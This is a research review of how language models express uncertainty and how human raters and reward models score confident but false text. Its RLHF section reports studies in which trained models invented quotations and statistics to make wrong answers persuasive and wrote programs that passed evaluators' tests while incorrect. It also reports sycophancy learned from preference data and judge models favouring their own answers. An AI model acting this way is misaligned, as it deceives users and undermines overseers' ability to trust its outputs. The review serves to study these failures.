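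Another measure is agreement across samples. Researchers ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and take the share of samples in a group as the confidence in that answer. *Semantic entropy* summarizes how spread out the groups are:

> *H* = −Σ *p*_c log₂ *p*_c

Here *p*_c is the share of samples with meaning *c*, and *H* is zero when all samples agree. *H* depends on how finely one compares the answers. In December 2023, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Compared as dates, the three have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Compared as years, they agree, so the entropy is zero. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so the year is right but all three dates are wrong.

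Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared the three approaches on 1,500 hard factual questions, using a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion weights. Agreement among 16 samples had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.596 for P(True) and 0.559 for stated confidence. The last two measures were close to certainty for most answers, right or wrong.

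The probabilities that language models state also often break the rule that a claim cannot be more probable than a more general version of it. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, wrote more specific and more general versions of uncertain claims, then asked seven models how likely each one was. GPT-4o gave the more specific version a lower probability than the original in 66% of pairs, and the more general version a higher one in 74%. The averages for all seven models were 58% and 72%. Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures, so some failures are ties rather than reversals.

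Agreement between samples can break a similar rule when researchers sample two questions separately. Matta and colleagues used questions that take two steps, such as finding a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. Supplying the answer to the first step makes the question easier, but on 31% of the questions the model's samples then agreed less. With only 16 samples per question, some of these cases may be due to chance. This cannot happen when researchers compare one set of samples at two levels of detail, because answers that give the same date also give the same year. Agreement within one set is therefore a convenient basis for choosing how much detail to give.

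### Answers at several levels

Most tests of factual knowledge accept an answer at only one level of detail, so they mark "1958" as wrong if the expected answer is "December 1, 1958". Yona and colleagues built a test that accepts several levels. For 12,452 questions about people, places and works, they had a language model write less specific but correct answers from short descriptions in Wikidata. Each question has about three accepted answers on average. For instance, the accepted answers to the question of who wrote *The Adding Machine* are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright".

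The test scores accuracy and informativeness. Accuracy is the share of answers that match any level. An answer that matches level *i* has an informativeness of *e*^(−λ(*i*−1)), where level 1 is the most specific and λ sets how fast the value falls as answers become less specific. A wrong answer has an informativeness of zero.

They also proposed decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), which samples several answers and has a language model write the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. For Mark Bils, it should produce "1958".

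Accepting coarser answers raised the measured accuracy of ordinary outputs by only about 5 points, because the two PaLM 2 models tested nearly always answered at the finest level of detail. With DRAG, the same change in scoring added nearly 20 points. Both figures compare two ways of scoring the same answers, so the error rates are a better guide to how much DRAG improves on ordinary decoding. The medium-sized PaLM 2 model answered 50% of questions wrongly, and DRAG reduced this to between 35% and 37%. Prompts that allowed the model to decline reduced errors by about as much, but the model then declined 20% of the questions. With DRAG, it declined 7% and gave a correct but coarser answer to 20%.

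Under standard scoring, accuracy fell steeply for less popular subjects. It levelled off when models used DRAG and the scoring accepted answers at several levels of detail. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have coarse knowledge of even very rare subjects.

The researchers acknowledge that part of the levelling off may be guessing, because a name often suggests a person's country, as it did on PopQA, but rarely their city. Some of the accepted answers also require no knowledge of the person. In a manual check of 124 questions, 6% included an answer like "a music label" when asked which label represents a singer. The levelling off is therefore good evidence that models can give safe answers about obscure people, but weaker evidence that they have stored anything about those people.

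### Real and invented names

Srinivas and colleagues tested whether models switch to general claims even without a special decoding method. They used Pythia, a series of base models from 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The models were all trained only on the Pile, a public text collection, so researchers can check how often a name appeared in the training text.

The test covers eight kinds of fact, including where a person was born, where a company has its headquarters and what position an athlete plays. Each fact becomes an unfinished sentence such as "Allan Peiper was born in", either alone or with one to three sentences of context. A newer model, Gemma 4, invented similar-sounding names to replace the real ones. In a sample of names, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the Pile, depending on the kind of fact, while the median invented name appeared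 at most twice.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the name to tell real names from invented ones. It had an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion weights and worked best just before the middle layers. A separate probe on the hidden state just before the completion predicted whether the model would name a particular thing or write a general description. It was no better than chance in early layers but became accurate in later ones.

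Srinivas and colleagues had another language model judge the birthplace completions of the models with 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights. Both models overwhelmingly named specific places, for invented people as well as real ones, although no birthplace can be right for a person who does not exist.

To rule out the possibility that a model makes a specific claim only because it has started a name and has to finish it, the researchers compared finished completions by their surprisal, −log *p*, which is lower for more probable completions. For each fact, Gemma wrote ten generic completions, such as "his birthplace" or "a region in his country". These had lower surprisal than specific completions in the smaller Pythia models, but the larger models favored specific completions, even when these were wrong and a correct generic one was available. Adding context about the person strengthened the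 preference for specific completions, including for invented people.

Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models favour common words because they lack the capacity to store rare names, while larger models match the style of online text, which is usually specific. This fits the compression argument, since a model that predicts biographies better will give more probability to place names after "was born in", even if it has no information about the person.

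The generic completions also make the test harder to interpret. Few writers would say that a cyclist "was born in his birthplace", so any good model of English should give that ending a low probability. A more natural way to be less specific than "Victoria" is to write "Australia". But the judge's instructions classed named places as specific and only descriptions such as "a region in Australia" as generic, so replacing the state with the country would not have counted as more generic. The experiment therefore shows that large base models rarely replace a name with a description, but it is weaker evidence of whether they choose a broader name when they are uncertain.

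The probe for real names is also limited, because it detects whether a name is familiar. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's "known entity" features found that a familiar name does not mean the model has the particular fact. Pythia is old and small by current standards, and Srinivas and colleagues' main results are for people and places.

### Genre or post-training

Pythia models have had no post-training, so their preference for specific completions must come from the text they learned to predict. An older study, *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022), found a much weaker preference in models that fill in a missing word. In sentences such as "Toronto is located in ____", the models only slightly preferred more specific answers, such as "Ontario" over "Canada". The two results are compatible because "Ontario" and "Canada" both fit the sentence well, while "his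 birthplace" does not. Together they suggest that the genre favours names over generic phrases more strongly than it favours the most specific name over a broader one.

Post-training may still add to the excess of detail if, for example, human raters prefer detailed answers. It also affects how reliably agreement across samples indicates accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and compared the size of the largest group with how often its answer was right. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of their size or whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident, meaning their samples agreed more often than they were right.

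Comparing three versions of Mistral 7B helps to isolate the cause. The base version and a version fine-tuned on sample answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

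The explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining corrects miscalibration because this lowers the loss. To correct its confidence in a meaning, a model has to predict its answer before writing the first token. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems before answering could not do that and were poorly calibrated. Preference training does not minimize the same loss, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

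Even a well-calibrated base model can give more detail than it has information for. If it lacks Vasslund's birthday, it will still give a full date in every sample, usually a different one. This suggests that the genre explains why each answer is so detailed, while post-training can hide the variation between samples that would show the date is a guess. Researchers could measure how much detail post-training adds by comparing how often a base model and its assistant version give full dates for people neither has information about.

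### Training a model to match detail to agreement

DRAG has to produce many answers to each question. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, tried to train models to choose the right level of detail in a single answer. Their main questions ask for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people. For each training question, they sampled 20 answers from the model and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. If the samples gave different days in 1879, the training answer was "1879". If no value had that much agreement, the training answer was "I don't know". The choice depended only on agreement, not on whether the shared value was true.

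They also defined a utility that rewards detail and penalizes errors. For a correct answer at level ℓ, it is

> *G*(ℓ) = log(Ω_prior/Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω_prior/Ω*)

where Ω_prior is the range of possibilities before any answer, Ω(ℓ) is the range that remains after an answer at level ℓ, and Ω* is the range at the finest level. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. For dates, Ω_prior is 1,000 years. A correct year leaves one year, and the finest level is one day, so the year scores log(1,000)/log(365,000), or 0.539. A correct decade scores 0.360, a correct month 0.733 and a correct day 1.

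These values determine how confident a model should be before it adds detail. If it gives the year a probability of 1 and the day a probability *p*, a full date has an expected utility of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This is more than the 0.539 for giving only the year if *p* is above about 77%. If the year is also uncertain, giving it is better than declining when its probability is above about 65%.

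The table gives average utility, multiplied by 100, on people left out of training. The "best fixed level" shortens all of a model's finer answers to the same level, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh chose this level afterwards, picking the one that scored highest on the test.

| Model and question | Original model | DRAG | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B, dates | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
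| LFM2.5 1.2B, places | −34.1 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12.0 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, dates | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, places | −19.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Training helped the three smaller models on both kinds of question. It did at least as well for them as the best fixed level, though the difference for LFM's dates is negligible. Training also improved Gemma, the largest model, on dates, but cutting its dates to the year worked better.

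Much of the improvement came from removing wrong details from partly right answers. Shortening Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, so more than half of its wrong answers became right without any new information. In a control experiment, Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on its own single answers, reworded at the same level of detail. Its accuracy on dates stayed at about 13%, compared with 58% after similar training on the shared values. A model can therefore learn to change its level of detail while learning few or no new facts.

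The benefit depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If wrong answers score 0 instead of −1, training lowers all four models' scores for places and Qwen's score for dates. The utility also does not distinguish a stored fact from a good guess. A correct country scores 0.505, and a model with no information about Vasslund could probably guess "Sweden" from the typically Swedish spelling of her name.

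On three sets of questions they had not trained on, the trained models also gave coarser answers more often when the original model had been less confident. Asked who wrote the *Henriade*, for example, LFM originally answered Jean Racine, and after training it answered that a French author wrote it. (The author is Voltaire.) On one of these sets, Ellinger and Groh compared the answers by a rule that ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The three smaller models' new answers ranked above their old ones more often than below them. Gemma's new answers ranked below its old ones more often than above them, mostly because it now gave wrong answers where it had previously declined. By the same rule, an empty answer like "an author" still ranked above each model's answers more often than below them, both before and after training.

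Gemma's results point to a weakness of using agreement, which is that samples can agree on a wrong detail. All 20 of its samples gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year, as did the trained model, but he was born in 1893. All 20 also gave Nairobi as the place where Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, died, but he died in Mombasa. Nairobi is strongly associated with Kenyatta, so this looks like the kind of error from real associations that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect from hidden states. Only 105 of Gemma's roughly 4,400 training answers were "I don't know", compared with 748 of about 3,500 for LFM. If post-training makes a model's samples agree too often, as Nakkiran and colleagues found, training on that agreement will teach the model to keep some details it should drop.

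### Long answers

A long answer contains many claims, and usually only some of them need to be less specific. In a 2023 demonstration, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that removing "very first" would have made the claim true.

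One method splits an answer into short claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly general versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if no version is above it. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many entities a claim could describe. If *E* is the set of all people and *E*_c is the set of people who fit the claim, its information is

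> *I*(*c*) = 1 − log|*E*_c| / log|*E*|

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, and plotted the error rate against the share of information kept. Making uncertain claims more general, instead of deleting them, reduced the area under this curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Stated confidence worked better than token probability or P(True), whereas Matta and colleagues found that P(True) worked better than stated confidence. The results may differ because Goren and colleagues had the model rate all the claims in a text together, which lets it compare them.

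In a biography of the film director George Cukor, the model gpt-oss-20b originally wrote that he was born on 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota. At a threshold of 75%, the method changed this to "in the 1890s in St. Paul, Minnesota". The decade is right, but Cukor was born in New York. The method kept the wrong city because the model's confidence in it was high. Across the whole text, the share of unsupported claims fell from 70% to 38%, while 68% of the information remained.

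At higher thresholds, the text can stop resembling a normal article. An account of the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign that spread online in 2014, originally named Oprah and Beyoncé among its participants. In the version revised at a 95% threshold, Oprah only "participated in an event" and Beyoncé only "joined an online activity". The error rate fell by about half, but so did the amount of information.

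Work on stronger models suggests they gain less from making claims more general. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a program that could keep each claim, replace it with one coarser version, or omit it. The program scored how well the available evidence supported each version, and the researchers set its thresholds on separate examples. They tested it on the 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. They gave a supported claim 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form, an omitted claim 0, and an unsupported claim −1.

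| Method | Share of claims supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or omit the whole answer | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Keep or omit each claim | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or omit each claim | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Perfect choice among the three | 100% | 0.936 |

Most of the improvement came from omitting unsupported claims; making claims coarser added only 0.011. The reported totals imply that the program made about 260 claims coarser, or 2% of all claims. GPT-5.4's drafts were already mostly supported, so there was little to correct. The gains were larger in Goren and colleagues' tests, where several of the models made far more errors.

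Editing after the fact also means generating and checking every claim separately. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), which likewise rewrites uncertain claims to be less specific, reports that fine-tuning can teach a model to do this directly. Its tests, like Ellinger and Groh's, used short factual questions, so it is still unclear how well a model can learn to vary its level of detail from claim to claim within a biography.

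## How human raters and reward models score false but fluent text

After fine-tuning a model on sample answers, developers usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. This could reduce factual errors, because a rater who notices one, such as a wrong birthplace, can mark the answer down. It could also make errors more convincing if raters respond more to confident wording than to the facts.

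### From preferences to a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*), and the widely used Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

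> *P*(rater prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

Here σ is the function that truth probes use to map a number to the range from 0 to 1. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices more probable under this formula.

A language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

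The reward models studied in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compute a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, *w* · *h* + *b*. This is the same formula as a linear probe without the final sigmoid, σ. Like a truth probe, a reward model can use anything that correlates with its labels, including length and confident wording.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between what a developer wants (such as a correct answer), the rating a person gives under time pressure, and the reward model's imitation of that rating. Training optimizes only the imitation, so the language model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of both the raters and the reward model.

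### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on raters' weaknesses, described in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The texts were written by four language models or taken from reference data. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

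These estimates cover only errors that crowdworkers noticed, and the workers' judgments of fact were related to their general impression of the answer. They marked an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different prompt, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the models' answers with a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in all the answers, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset themselves as "experts". The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

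| Instructed tone | According to crowdworkers | According to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the reverse of the experts' order. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

The experts checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each of five instructions (the other two asked for simple or complex language). The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% comes from about two answers, so the experiment is weak evidence that assertive answers contain more errors. The gap between experts and crowdworkers is much larger. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers at a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes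 on each pair.

Ratings of assertiveness also correlated strongly with ratings of quality (0.68). Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. The models also differed in other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

In the regression, the factual errors that crowdworkers noticed lowered the ratings. This contradicts DeVilling's (2025) stronger claim in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF rewards the impression of reliability and gives models no incentive at all to be truthful.

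Later studies suggest that hedging helps readers only when the hedged claims are the ones likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged messages about moves in a puzzle. When the messages had no hedges, people accepted 79.0% of the correct moves. When the researchers hedged the messages about wrong moves, people accepted fewer correct moves (73.7%) but were better at telling right from wrong. When the hedges followed a measure of GPT-4.1's uncertainty, acceptance of correct moves fell to 60.1% without a similar benefit. The measure was only weakly related to error, so many hedges were misplaced.

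Readers can also miss a correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Most of the ways models disagreed with a statement did not reliably convey that it was inaccurate.

Language models hedge less than people do, at least when they try to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people or language models advised quiz-takers, and the human advisers used hedging words about 40% more often. The paper suggests that a confident style wins trust but may backfire when quiz-takers know the advice is wrong.

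### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. They trained models either to answer questions about a long passage, by choosing between two answers and arguing for the choice, or to write programs. For the questions, they trained a Llama 2 model with one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

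Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The table compares the models before and after RLHF. The last two columns give the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only problems that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
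|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Both versions of the model invented evidence for wrong answers, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. In one case it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators much less often.

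*The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites this study as a real-world demonstration of what a flawed reward can do. However, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

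The reviewers repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original experiment. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again cut its passages short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy remained near chance, so most of the improvement came from providing the full passages. The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

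The reviewers did not repeat the human evaluations, and they did not correct the programming experiments or those that used the task-specific reward model. A model can also become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more convincing. The original study is still good evidence that training against a reward that cannot measure correctness makes wrong answers more persuasive, but it does not reliably show how often this happens in ordinary preference training.

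For obscure facts, though, ordinary training may resemble the flawed experiment more than the corrected one. If a model has stored nothing about Henrike Vasslund and the reward model has no source on her, both lack the equivalent of the passage. Training can then make a biography of her sound better but not make it more accurate.

### How much checking makes guessing unprofitable

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how the amount of checking affects what a model learns. Suppose an answer about Vasslund can either name her university or leave it out. Naming it earns *s* points for detail. The name is right with probability *p*, and the rater checks it with probability *v*. If the rater checks and finds an error, the answer loses *c* points. Leaving the university out earns nothing and costs nothing. The expected score for naming it is *s* − *v*(1 − *p*)*c*, so guessing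 pays when

> *s* > *v*(1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose *s* = 1, *c* = 5 and *p* = 0.3. Training then favours naming a university unless *v*, the share of claims that raters check, is above 1/(0.7 × 5), or about 29%. Below that threshold, it favours naming one even though the name is wrong 70% of the time. If checking reveals only half of the errors, the threshold rises to about 57%.

A total guess is only slightly easier to discourage. For a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, the threshold is about 20%. At *p* = 0.9, guessing still raises the expected score even if raters check every claim, because the expected penalty is only half a point. A developer who values detail may accept this, but one answer in ten will then name the wrong university.

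By a rough estimate from Hosking and colleagues' figures, crowdworkers found only about 21% of the faulty answers written without a tone instruction (4.3/20.3), even if every answer they marked did contain an error. The rate was about 9% for assertive answers and 57% for cautious ones. With *s* = 1 and *p* = 0.3, discouraging a guess would take a penalty of about 7 points at a 21% detection rate and about 16 points at 9%. These rates concern whole answers rather than single claims and come from small samples, but they suggest that an assertive tone could raise the expected reward for guessing by making errors less likely to be found.

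### Reward models and style

A reward model that scores answers without looking anything up can detect errors only from what it has learned. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested whether nearly 40 such models put correctness ahead of style. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the test has about 1,330 prompts, each with three acceptable and three faulty answers. Each set of three has a concise answer, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the hard comparisons, the acceptable answer has a simpler style than the faulty one, and even the best models struggled to beat random guessing.

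Some newer reward models do little better. Liu and colleagues tested five, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. On hard comparisons, these models chose the right answer 52.5% of the time on average, and the best did so 60.0% of the time. The researchers also collected Arena votes in which people's choices conflicted with style. The reward models agreed with these voters only 20% to 51% of the time. Agreement was low partly because the votes were picked for being untypical, so even a reward model that perfectly imitated the average voter would do badly on them. These percentages also measure agreement with voters, who may be wrong about the facts.

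Liu and colleagues reduced the influence of style without retraining the reward models. For an attribute such as length, they estimated a direction *C* along which the hidden states vary with that attribute, then removed some of it from the weights that produce the score:

> *w*′ = *w* − λ × (*w* · *C*)/(*C* · *C*) × *C*

If λ is 1, moving a hidden state along *C* no longer changes the score. Editing several attributes at once raised average accuracy on the hard comparisons from 52.5% to 60.8%. Language models trained with an edited reward model wrote answers with less padding and flattery, and an automatic judge rated their quality about the same.

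Reward models also penalize expressions of doubt, even when the doubt is justified. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to right and wrong answers. A good reward model that can answer the question should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five models tested, including the leader on a major benchmark, scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. A language model trained on such scores would learn to stop hedging, whether or not its answers were correct.

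Reward models are less consistent in how they treat length. On school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model was biased towards longer answers, while several newer ones too often scored a concise wrong answer above a lengthened right one. Developers had trained the newer models on data chosen to remove the bias towards length, and apparently overcorrected. A standard penalty for long answers would make the newer models worse.

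Tests can also overstate how well reward models detect false claims. For its questions on factual accuracy, *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared errors a model made naturally with subtle errors it was told to make. The natural errors, which are the ones that matter in training, were harder for reward models to detect.

### Adjusting public leaderboards for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes, with one score for each model. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

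> *P*(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · *z*)

Here β_A and β_B are the models' scores, *z* measures differences in style between the two answers, and γ measures how much each difference affects the vote. For length, the difference before normalization is (*L*_A − *L*_B)/(*L*_A + *L*_B), which is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The other style features were counts of headings, lists and bold text.

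Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The method does not separate a preference for length itself from a preference for the extra substance that longer answers often contain. It also does not account for factual accuracy, so a model that writes short, plain and false answers could gain from it.

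Other leaderboards and later versions adjust for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added adjustments for emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Developers have a reason to optimize for such votes. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

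In July 2026, Arena began to measure factual accuracy directly. *Factuality in the Arena* describes how search agents checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons between models. About 87% of claims were true in ordinary conversations, and 89% in conversations where models could search the web. Models that users preferred were only slightly more accurate, and most of the top models lost points as the ranking gave more weight to accuracy. Users' ratings of nearly every provider's models had risen over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models had become steadily more accurate.

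This comparison is the broadest evidence that votes and accuracy are largely unrelated in current models, but it uses averages for whole models. If most models make true claims at similar rates, accuracy cannot explain much of the difference in their popularity, even if users mark answers down for every error they notice. The comparison also relies on automated checks and measures the average accuracy of the claims in an answer rather than their usefulness.

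Language models can't simply replace human voters as judges. Arena reported in September 2026 that models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those answers.

### Calibration before and after preference training

Preference training can also remove the signs of uncertainty in a base model's outputs. Suppose a model's evidence gives a 60% chance that Vasslund was born in Gävle and a 40% chance that it was Malmö. Pretraining's penalty, −log *p*, is lowest on average if the model gives the two towns those probabilities. During preference training, however, if "Gävle" has a slightly higher expected score, the model maximizes its reward by answering "Gävle" every time. Its samples then agree completely, although the answer has only a 60% chance of being right. Developers usually limit how far a model can move from its starting point, which weakens this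 effect.

*Mapping from Meaning* cites earlier work that found that the range of outputs collapsed after RLHF. This collapse could explain why GPT-4 became less well calibrated after post-training, and why preference training harmed calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that post-training still harms calibration, even when accuracy improves. It attributes part of the effect to the conversation format, because assistants are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user. Preferences are therefore not the only cause. The direct comparisons cover GPT-4 and open models such as Mistral 7B, so the size of the effect in the newest assistants is uncertain.

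Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee useful confidence either. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rewards for correct mathematics answers. The model's confidence before it began to reason had an average AUROC of 0.32 on four tests, worse than random guessing.

Preference training can also make a model's answers depend on what the user believes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users excessively.

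### Raters with time, sources and help

Raters detect many more errors when they have the time and means to check. In ordinary answers, the experts in the tone experiment found errors at nearly five times the rate that crowdworkers did. The corrected passage experiment also shows that preference training can improve accuracy. Its reward model had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena, but training against that reward model raised accuracy by 23 points once it received the passage. The experiment measured accuracy in reading a supplied text, so it doesn't show that the same training would improve recall of obscure facts.

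In October 2025, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of how to help raters check facts. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, which skilled raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Crowdworkers with no particular training in fact-checking judged 75.1% of them correctly. Taking the majority vote for each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%.

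An AI system that searched the web and quoted evidence was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the system was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the system decide the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall.

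The researchers then gave crowdworkers different parts of the system's output for the difficult sentences. Only search results with selected quotations clearly helped, raising the accuracy of individual raters from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the system's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than raters with no help, but raters who saw only the quotations did not. A majority vote of raters who had the quotations brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

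These results fit the earlier evidence about tone, since a finished argument can persuade raters whether or not it is right, while a quotation leaves them to judge for themselves. The results do not show how much a language model would improve if developers trained it on the better labels. Raters also checked the sentences one at a time, whereas preference raters usually compare whole answers that may contain dozens of claims.

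The benefit did not last as raters gained experience. In a later round, crowdworkers from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences.

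## Rewards and scoring rules that depend on correctness

When a grader compares each answer with a known correct one, fluent style alone earns no points. Training on such a test can still lead a model to guess. A model with no information about Henrike Vasslund scores zero if it gives no birthplace for her, but it may score a point if it names a Swedish town.

### Scoring with a stated threshold

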